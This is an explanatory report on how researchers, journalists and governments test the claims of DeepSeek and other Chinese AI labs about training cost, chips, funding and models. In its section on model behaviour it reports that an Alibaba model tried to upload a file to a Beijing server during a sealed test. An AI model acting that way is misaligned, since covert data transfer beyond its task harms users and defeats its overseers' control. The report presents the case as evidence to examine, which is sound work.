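# How Outsiders Check the Claims of DeepSeek and Other Chinese AI Labs

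## The labs, their models and the evidence outsiders can use

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, is the best known of several Chinese labs that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since January 2025, foreign researchers, journalists, rival companies and governments have tried to check these labs' claims about how little they spent, which chips they used and how good their models are. They have also investigated matters the labs say little about, such as which topics a model avoids, where users' conversations are sent, and whether a lab trained on the outputs of American models. These outsiders cannot inspect the labs' data centres or accounts, so they rely on what the labs publish and on evidence from elsewhere.

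### The January 2025 shock

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the computing behind AI, compared it with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from the previous autumn. DeepSeek quoted scores for both models on eleven benchmarks, and o1 led on six, so their performance was close. R1 was much cheaper, at $2.20 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) against $60 for o1, and anyone could download R1 and run it without paying DeepSeek.

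Newspapers combined this with a figure from the paper on V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek (2026) lists V3 in its release log under 26 December 2024. In the paper, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, which newspapers rounded to "$6M" in headlines. Anyone who took this for the cost of the whole project could conclude that a lab with restricted access to American chips had caught up very cheaply, and that American companies had ordered far more hardware than they needed. On 27 January, the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17 percent. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any US company.

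That same week, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had more daily traffic than Claude or Gemini. They also objected that the press had treated one component of DeepSeek's costs as the total. Others suspected DeepSeek of lying about the cost of that component, but Epoch AI thought it implausible that DeepSeek had lied.

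### How a lab trains and releases a model

A language model predicts the next token in a text using a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the lab feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little each time the model predicts wrongly. DeepSeek trained V3 this way on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia chips for about 55 days. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

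Post-training turns a base model into a useful one. DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning for R1, and Epoch AI reconstructed the process from the R1 paper. The model attempts each question many times. A program scores the attempts, for instance by running the code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the right one, and the lab then adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored above the average for that question. Near the end, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it on about 600,000 examples of reasoning produced by an intermediate version of R1, plus 200,000 samples of other kinds.

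The lab can then put the model in an app, sell access through an interface (an API) that other companies' software calls, publish a technical report on how it built the model, or publish the weights. DeepSeek did all four with its current model family. DeepSeek (2026) opened V4.1-Flash to paying developers on 10 September 2026 and linked a technical report from the announcement. The files are on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, examine its internals or retrain it without the lab knowing. However, open weights do not include the training data or any log of the training run.

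Labs often release a model's weights last. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), published on 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, began selling access to the model that day and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared on 5 November, so the weights came on time or about a day late. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two extra weeks of safety testing because the model was skilled at cybersecurity. The model's licence is also stricter than DeepSeek's. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a company with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service.

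Test results can depend on whether outsiders run the downloaded weights or use the lab's own service. Downloaded weights stay the same, but a lab can replace a hosted model without changing the name users request. Since 14 September 2026, DeepSeek has answered requests for its older V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, and it plans to do so until V4.1-Pro launches. DeepSeek announced the switch, but a researcher who missed the notice would attribute V4.1-Flash's results to V4-Pro. A lab's chatbot app can also include an application filter, which is software that blocks or deletes answers regardless of what the model produces.

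### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The "teacher" answers a large set of prompts, and the "student" learns to produce similar answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models because it cheaply gives a small model some of the skill of a big one. DeepSeek did it openly with R1, using 800,000 samples to teach smaller models to reason step by step. Patel and colleagues thought this was perhaps the most interesting part of the R1 paper, and pointed out that anyone could now build a similar training set from R1's published reasoning.

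Distillation works the same way when the teacher model belongs to a competitor, but the competitor may not allow it. OpenAI's terms of service, for example, forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. So an accusation of distillation against a Chinese lab is a claim about whose outputs the lab used and on what terms, and showing that the lab distils is not enough to settle it.

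### The labs and their current models

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). High-Flyer used AI for trading and already owned a large stock of chips, and the two firms still shared staff and machines in early 2025. DeepSeek is no longer simply High-Flyer's property, because it took outside investment for the first time in 2026. Liang led that round himself and kept control of the company, according to Jiang (2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The backers of a second round included the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek's latest model is an update of V4.1-Flash dated 17 October (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*).

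Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. The company says on its Kimi blog that K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class, compared with 552 billion parameters for V4.1-Flash.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, which many researchers outside China know as a source of free models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 but did not release the weights. Outsiders can query it only through Alibaba's own services.

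Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Z.ai is its international brand, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) explains. GLM-5.4 reached subscribers to its coding service on 23 November. Zhipu plans to open the paid interface after a safety assessment and also to publish the weights, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Its managers expect a much larger GLM-5.5 in December.

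Four more companies come up less often. MiniMax, in Shanghai, released M3.1 Flash in mid-October, according to 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026). StepFun, also in Shanghai, is a start-up founded in 2023 and led by Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft. Its models are called Step. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay, builds the Ling models. In November it published a medical one, LingSante-3.1-flash, according to 第一财经's news round-up *AI进化速递* (2026). ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot on its own Seed models.

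### The chips and the export rules

To understand the labs' claims about cost and hardware, outsiders need to know which chips American rules allow Chinese companies to buy. These rules have changed repeatedly, and Nvidia has designed several chips to fall just within their limits.

| Date | What the US government did | What Nvidia could sell to China afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | Barred the A100 and H100 without a licence | The A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
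| October 2023 | Extended the bar to the A800 and H800 | The H20, with far less arithmetic power |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | None of its leading AI chips |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20, with 15 percent of the revenue going to the government | The H20, under licence |
| December 2025 | President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved customers, for a 25 percent cut | The H20; H200 sales still needed licences |
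| January 2026 | Commerce Department began to judge H200 applications case by case | The H200, under licence |

The H100, H200, H800 and H20 all belong to the Hopper generation, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, a disadvantage when thousands of chips work on one model. For the H20, Nvidia reduced computing speed instead. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, so it runs finished models comparatively well. Neither the December announcement nor the January rule extended to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

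American export rules changed over time, so a chip's presence in China proves little without the date of purchase. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restriction existed. A company that bought H800s in the summer of 2023 broke no American rule, but one that imported them without a licence a year later did. The date matters less for Blackwell chips, which were never freely sold to China. Even then, a Chinese lab may have rented the chips in a data centre abroad, which is different from smuggling them in.

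### Four kinds of evidence

The most plentiful evidence comes from the labs' own technical reports, launch posts and licences. These statements commit a lab to details that outsiders can test, and they deserve more trust when they run against the lab's interest. But labs choose which results to emphasise. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it advertised coding scores near the top of the field, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Alibaba's own charts were less favourable, as Stan noted. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test, DeepSWE, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, but on another, Terminal-Bench, it scored 48.5 against 59.6 for Opus and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Alibaba hadn't hidden these results, but anyone who read only the announcement would have got the wrong idea.

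Outsiders can also examine the model or the app directly. This evidence comes closest to an experiment, because a sceptic can repeat the check. DeepSeek described V3 as having 671 billion parameters, most of them in "experts", blocks of the network of which only a few work on any given token. Epoch AI checked this figure using the dimensions in DeepSeek's published configuration file. V3 has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert has three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, which makes about 653 billion parameters in total. The remainder is a plausible size for the rest of the network, so DeepSeek's claim about size holds.

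A model's behaviour is harder to interpret than arithmetic. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment. If others can reproduce the attempt, that shows what the model does under those conditions, but not that anyone at Alibaba wanted it to. Outsiders have also examined more than the models' answers. Researchers have searched published weights for signs of Blackwell chips, and in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet.

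Outsiders can also use records that third parties keep for their own purposes, such as customs declarations, a cloud company's customer accounts, an AI company's logs of who sent which prompts, and a company register. These records are more credible because the keeper usually made them before any dispute arose, and they can show that a transaction took place and when. Working out who was behind it, known as attribution, often takes further inference. The public can consult a company register but has to take a rival lab's account of its private logs largely on trust.

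刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, used public Chinese registry data in November to trace DeepSeek's second funding round. A new partnership, which 31 partners had just joined, had become a shareholder in DeepSeek. A Tencent subsidiary held 9.5653 percent of the partnership, and three CATL funds together held the same share. Liang kept control of the partnership because he owned 99 percent of the firm that managed it. These details are solid, but the registry contained no figure for the round as a whole, only registered contributions of about 3.4 billion yuan.

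That figure came from people who spoke to reporters. They put the round at about 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion), with about 10 billion each from Tencent and CATL. DeepSeek had not commented on the amount. Testimony to journalists or officials is often the only way to learn about money, motives and decisions that never reach a public document. It is also the hardest evidence to check, since the speaker may be guessing or may want the story to spread. In this case, the registered share allows a partial check. Ten billion is 9.5 percent of 105.5 billion, very near that share, so whoever supplied the numbers probably knew how the investors had divided the round. The total remains unconfirmed, because doubling every sum would give the same percentages.

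## Checking DeepSeek's training-cost claim

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 is easier to test than most claims about money because the company published the quantities behind it. An outsider can redo the multiplication, compare the result with what Nvidia's chips can do, and then ask which costs DeepSeek left out. Much of the public argument in early 2025 was not based on what DeepSeek had actually claimed.

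### What DeepSeek claimed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training cost as $5.576 million in a table in its introduction. DeepSeek calculated this from GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

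DeepSeek probably never paid the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It ran most of its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, so the $2 is an assumed value for machine time. At $1 an hour the same run would cost $2.8 million, and at $4 it would cost $11.2 million. Since the total depends on the assumed price, the number of GPU-hours is the claim worth checking.

DeepSeek said the table's totals exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see whether it matters.) The table also has no line for salaries or chip purchases. During post-training, DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to help teach V3 to reason. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training probably exclude that model's own training, since DeepSeek later put the training of R1-Zero,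 the forerunner of R1, at 101,000 GPU-hours.

Many readers saw the figure without these limits. TechSpot, for example, reported that R1 had cost $5.576 million to train, but that was V3's cost, and DeepSeek had not yet published one for R1. TechSpot then gave $1.6 billion as the true cost, citing SemiAnalysis. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) put the cost at "$1.3 bn, not $6 mn" in its headline. Both outlets presented an estimate of a company's spending on machines as the corrected cost of one training run.

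### Could the chips have done it?

Researchers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Only active parameters count, meaning those used for a given token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

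DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the total number of operations by the chip-seconds gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 of the faster type can manage at most about 990 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips would have run at roughly 35 percent of the 16-bit peak or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, a share called utilization. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit and the rest at higher precision, so neither percentage is exactly right.

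Both are easy to believe. If every chip had run at its 8-bit peak throughout, the job would still have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours. Any claim below that would have been impossible, and DeepSeek's is nearly six times higher. A sceptic who mistakenly put all 671 billion parameters into the formula, instead of only the active ones, would get more than 6,000 trillion operations per second, three times what the chip can do, and could wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had lied.

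The formula slightly undercounts operations because it ignores most of the computation that relates the tokens of a text to one another. DeepSeek's engineers later gave a fuller count of 250 billion operations per token, compared with the formula's 222 billion, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. With the higher count, each chip would have performed about 390 trillion operations per second, still only 39 percent of the 16-bit peak.

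Other labs' disclosures provide a comparison. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the training effort behind several open models. One is Apertus-70B, from a Swiss public research project, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters on every token. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in about 6 million GPU-hours, also on Hopper chips. By the same formula, each chip performed about 290 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek's rate was a little higher, which its 8-bit arithmetic could explain. The guide also lists 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, so DeepSeek is not the only lab to report a run of this size.

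People became suspicious when they compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that this takes 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3. If the two training sets were of similar size, the design of the models explains most of the gap in GPU-hours, and DeepSeek's claim doesn't require implausibly high performance from its chips. It is more surprising that V3 could match a model that does almost ten times the arithmetic, but anyone can test that by running V3.

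*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates the training cost from general rules about how much computation language models need. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, which suggests 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of V3's size, close to the reported 14.8 trillion. The paper's formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's because the paper assumes cheaper computing. The check does not use the reported GPU-hours, but it is only partly independent because it starts from DeepSeek's description of the model.

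### Epoch AI's analysis

Epoch AI did the main calculation soon after R1 appeared and got a utilization of about 23 percent. This is higher than 17 percent because Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the version of the H800 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot, which has a lower 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second. Both figures are unremarkable. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek's reported hours were, if anything, high for such a model, and that the puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

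Its answer was communication between chips. V3's experts are spread over many chips, so for almost every token, the cluster has to send a list of 7,168 numbers to each of the eight experts in use in each of 58 layers. At two bytes per number and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 10²⁰ bytes. If all of it travelled over the network between servers at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, it would take more than 11 days. The results also have to travel back, and adjusting the parameters causes more traffic of the same kind. Communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of the run.

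DeepSeek got around this partly by sending data while the chips were calculating. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, because chips inside one server exchange data about four times faster than chips in different ones. The H800's slow links would explain why DeepSeek put so much effort into this and still ended up with modest utilization. It would be odd for someone inventing a utilization figure to choose one that fits the hardware's weak point so well.

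Some people thought V3 must have used more computation than DeepSeek reported, because Meta's Llama 3 70B used around twice the reported amount and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed V3's better performance to progress in methods, since Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's design improvements, and possibly to better data. It found no evidence of underreporting.

That conclusion is fair, though it is weaker than a confirmation. Outsiders can verify the parameter count from the published weights, but the token count and GPU-hours come from DeepSeek. If the company had trained on twice as much text for twice as long and reported half of each number, the calculated utilization would be the same. Outsiders also cannot check DeepSeek's statement that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat part of the run. DeepSeek's account is more credible because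 14.8 trillion tokens is an ordinary amount for a model of this kind, and because a false account would have had to stay consistent across a long and detailed report.

### What the company spent on everything else

Patel and colleagues made the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total spending. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, and they estimated the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate them. They were also "confident" that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in the chips themselves.

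These totals depend on several assumptions. Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so chips were presumably mostly H20s, but they also wrote that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order, and it is unclear how many had arrived. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, so part of the $1.6 billion belongs to a hedge fund's ordinary business. The analysts referred readers to their Accelerator Model for details, but SemiAnalysis sells that product, so the public cannot see which purchases or prices went into the estimate. The estimate also does not explain how DeepSeek might have obtained the barred H100s.

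Deccan Herald's figure of $1.3 billion came from the same SemiAnalysis report and also referred to spending on servers. The newspaper published on 1 February 2025, a day after SemiAnalysis, whose article now gives $1.6 billion. SemiAnalysis may have revised its figure, but neither publication explains the difference. Deccan Herald also wrote that much of the $1.3 billion went on operating the machines, but SemiAnalysis counted operating costs separately.

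The $1.6 billion and the $5.576 million do not conflict, because the first is the price of a stock of machines that lasts for years and the second values about two months' use of a small part of it. They also imply a similar price for computing. If the 50,000 chips last four years and the $944 million covers the same period, the total is about $2.5 billion, or $51,000 per chip, which works out at $1.45 for every hour of those four years. Chips sit idle some of the time, and if DeepSeek's were busy 70 percent of the time, each hour of use would cost about $2, the price DeepSeek assumed. That price is therefore no reason for someone who accepts SemiAnalysis's estimate to reject DeepSeek's.

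The comparison still shows how little of DeepSeek's activity the $5.576 million figure covers. V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours are about 0.6 percent of what 50,000 chips can deliver in a year. Some of the rest went into research that made V3 possible. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing one of its main innovations, a method that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while answering. The full cost of creating V3 must therefore be well above $5.576 million, but no outsider knows by how much, because DeepSeek has not said how it divided its machines between research, customers and trading.

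In an interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

The $5.576 million should be compared with the cost of an American company's final training run. Patel and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. By that estimate V3 was several times cheaper, though the figure for Claude is less precise. Comparing V3's final run with the billions Anthropic raised from investors, or with an American company's spending on data centres, greatly exaggerates the difference.

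### The extra cost of R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gave no training cost, and Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate. They argued that the reinforcement learning must have taken a lot of computing, and that publishing the amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its public image suggested. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), and DeepSeek put the missing numbers in the supplement.

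Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same 512 chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and preparing training examples took another 5,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Including V3, which R1 was built on, the total rises to about 2.9 million GPU-hours and $5.9 million, of which the reasoning training made up only 5 percent.

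Several outlets reported the added cost of training R1 on top of V3 as the full cost, after reporting V3's cost as R1's in January 2025. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* put the cost at $294,000 "all told". heise online's *Deepseek-R1* called the new figure significantly lower than earlier estimates, and a copy of a Reuters story ran under the headline *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025). Even Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, had a line under the headline about a model made for $300,000, though the article correctly added the roughly $6 million for the base model.

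DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 conflicts with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about $1 million, since both cover the training that turned V3 into R1. If DeepSeek's figure is right, Epoch AI's estimate was too high by a factor of more than three. Epoch AI took the length and number of training steps from the January paper but had to guess how many answers the model produced at each step. It assumed 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this was the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

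According to the supplement, DeepSeek trained a smaller model in a similar way with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, or 512 answers per step, where Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. If the batches for R1-Zero were similar, Epoch AI overestimated the computation by a factor of about a hundred. It must then also have greatly overestimated the chips' efficiency, and the two errors partly cancelled out. R1's cost is harder to check than V3's because reinforcement learning depends a good deal on settings that a lab may not publish. In pretraining, the computation can be worked out from two published numbers, and chips reach fairly predictable speeds.

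DeepSeek's $294,000 figure looks reasonable next to a disclosure from MiniMax, another Chinese lab. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that MiniMax spent three weeks on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, also with 512 H800s. The run took about 258,000 GPU-hours and cost $530,000, not quite twice DeepSeek's total, for a model with somewhat more active parameters. DeepSeek's reported use of 512 chips, only a quarter of the cluster it had already disclosed for V3, also weakens the theory that the company had been hiding a huge amount of computing power.

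The cost figure again covers only the successful runs. DeepSeek wrote that it had first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, and the supplement has a section on unsuccessful attempts, but the cost table has no line for either.

Peer review did little to verify the cost. Referees normally judge a manuscript and don't audit the company that wrote it. According to Scientific American, the referees' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety, and to describe the model in less human terms. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the referees, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. Neither the Scientific American article nor Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*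 mentions anyone checking GPU-hours against machine logs or accounts.

Outsiders could also check the hours by repeating the training and timing it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said that other labs' attempts to replicate it suggested the recipe for reasoning works. Those attempts support the method but don't show how long DeepSeek's own run took. An exact repeat is impossible without the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticizes the paper's supplement for listing how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not where the material came from.

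### V4 and the missing cost table

DeepSeek has been less open about the cost of its newer models. The introduction and the chapters on infrastructure and pretraining in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its next generation, give no GPU-hours, dollar figure or cluster size. DeepSeek did publish the number of active parameters and training tokens, so we can still use the formula to estimate the computation. The last two columns below show what V4 would have cost if DeepSeek's chips had worked at the same rate as for V3 and the price were still $2 an hour.

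| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations in pretraining | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million (reported) | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million (estimate) | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million (estimate) | $16 million |

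The operation count is fairly reliable, and by that measure V4-Pro needed about three times as much computation as V3. The estimated hours and dollars are much less certain. DeepSeek did not identify the training chips in those chapters, and a different chip would change both the speed and the price. V4-Pro's training also went less smoothly than V3's. DeepSeek reported "notable instability challenges" and said that it had sometimes returned to an earlier state of the model. The formula does not count any work that DeepSeek had to repeat. One of DeepSeek's remedies slowed training by about 20 percent while it was on, although DeepSeek said that the effect on the whole run was negligible.

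It also covers only pretraining, and V4's post-training was more elaborate than V3's. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning on each, and then used them as teachers for a single final model. An outsider could ignore post-training for V3, where it took 5,000 of 2.8 million GPU-hours, but doing so for V4 would be risky. Epoch AI's experience with R1 suggests that an estimate made without DeepSeek's settings could be wrong by a large factor.

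## Tracing chips through sales records, officials and sources

The cost calculations for V3 and R1 relied on DeepSeek's claim that it trained both models on H800s. To test that claim, outsiders try to trace chips from the seller to the lab. An Nvidia chip usually passes through a server maker, and often a distributor or a cloud company, before a lab uses it. Each sale can leave an invoice, a customs entry or a witness. Investigators have learned a lot about sellers and middlemen this way, but much less about which chips any particular lab received.

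### Bought, rented, smuggled or made in China

News stories about "banned chips" often mix up cases that are legally very different. Some chips, like High-Flyer's A100s, reached China before the ban, so finding them in a Chinese data centre doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. American rules generally allowed this unless the customer was on a US trade blacklist or the exporter knew that the customer was helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to a June 2025 Reuters story that NDTV reprinted as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The chips' owner and its ultimate parent also had to be headquartered outside China, as the chip-smuggling researcher Erich Grunewald explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce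 Department announced new limits on these rentals. China's foreign ministry replied that the limits infringed the legitimate rights of Chinese enterprises, according to ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

A server lease may not reveal who is using the servers, as a case in Malaysia shows. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew there with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia servers and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Their company had earlier leased the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian data centre asked the client to register a local company, Tom's Hardware reported. An investigator who found the new lease would therefore see a Malaysian firm's name. Malaysia's trade ministry looked into the case but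 did not name the Chinese company.

Smuggling means physically moving restricted chips into China without a licence, which breaks American law. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling the chips inside China is legal. Dealers there can therefore advertise, and journalists can find them. A lab may also use Chinese-made chips, mostly Huawei's Ascend line. It has little reason to hide these and may want to exaggerate their role.

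### The allegations about DeepSeek

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis made the first detailed allegation in January 2025. They believed DeepSeek had access to roughly 50,000 Hopper chips, of which the 10,000 or so H100s were suspicious. They disputed the claim, then circulating, that all 50,000 were H100s, and wrote that the chips were in more than one place. They did not publish evidence for the 10,000, and "access" could include rented machines.

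On 16 April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. In its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee wrote that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which it "may" have obtained by circumventing export controls. The committee took the number from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025), so it is not a second, independent finding. The 10,000 chips added to the earlier count were High-Flyer's old A100s, so the H100s, now a sixth of the total, were still the only chips that DeepSeek could hardly have bought legally in China.

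The committee also asked Nvidia for information on customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia denied wrongdoing. It said its large Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the products went elsewhere, such as to the United States and Taiwan, and not to China.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. The official also said that DeepSeek had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was trying to get remote access to American chips in data centres there. But the official would not say whether the evasion had succeeded and gave no details of the shell companies. Using shell companies to evade the controls could be a crime, but renting chips abroad was generally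 legal.

Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s acquired after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000. Reuters couldn't verify the number. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". DeepSeek did not answer questions about its chips or the shell companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond.

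In a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said that internal Nvidia records showed the company's staff helping DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s. An internal Nvidia report also gave V3's training time as 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's paper gives the same number, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it, and it shouldn't count as a second measurement. The technical help is better evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, because engineers who worked with DeepSeek on its training would probably have known which chips it was using. The committee also had a strong reason to publicise any record of H100s, yet it described H800s.

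The same letter accused DeepSeek of running on Nvidia chips "restricted from export to China". By 2026 that description applied to any H800, including one that DeepSeek had bought legally.

DeepSeek probably had some H100s, since SemiAnalysis, Reuters' three sources and the official all said so. But they may have relied on some of the same people, and none of them published an invoice, a serial number or a photograph. Owning H100s also wouldn't show that DeepSeek lied about V3, because it could still have trained that model on H800s.

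### Customs, company and court records

When goods go from one country to another, both customs services should record them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The difference makes sense if exporters hide the shipments from Malaysian officials while Chinese buyers, who break no Chinese law, declare them on arrival.

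But two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port. Customs codes are also too broad to separate AI servers from cheap laptops on their own, as Tom's Hardware noted about a jump in Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia. Smugglers may also lie on customs forms. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport stopped 72 servers with AI chips worth $13 million that had been declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

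Individual shipment records are more precise but cover far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records and found another 56 restricted chips, which universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts. The procurement records name the buyers, but private labs don't normally publish tenders, so a similar search for DeepSeek could find nothing even if it had bought thousands of chips.

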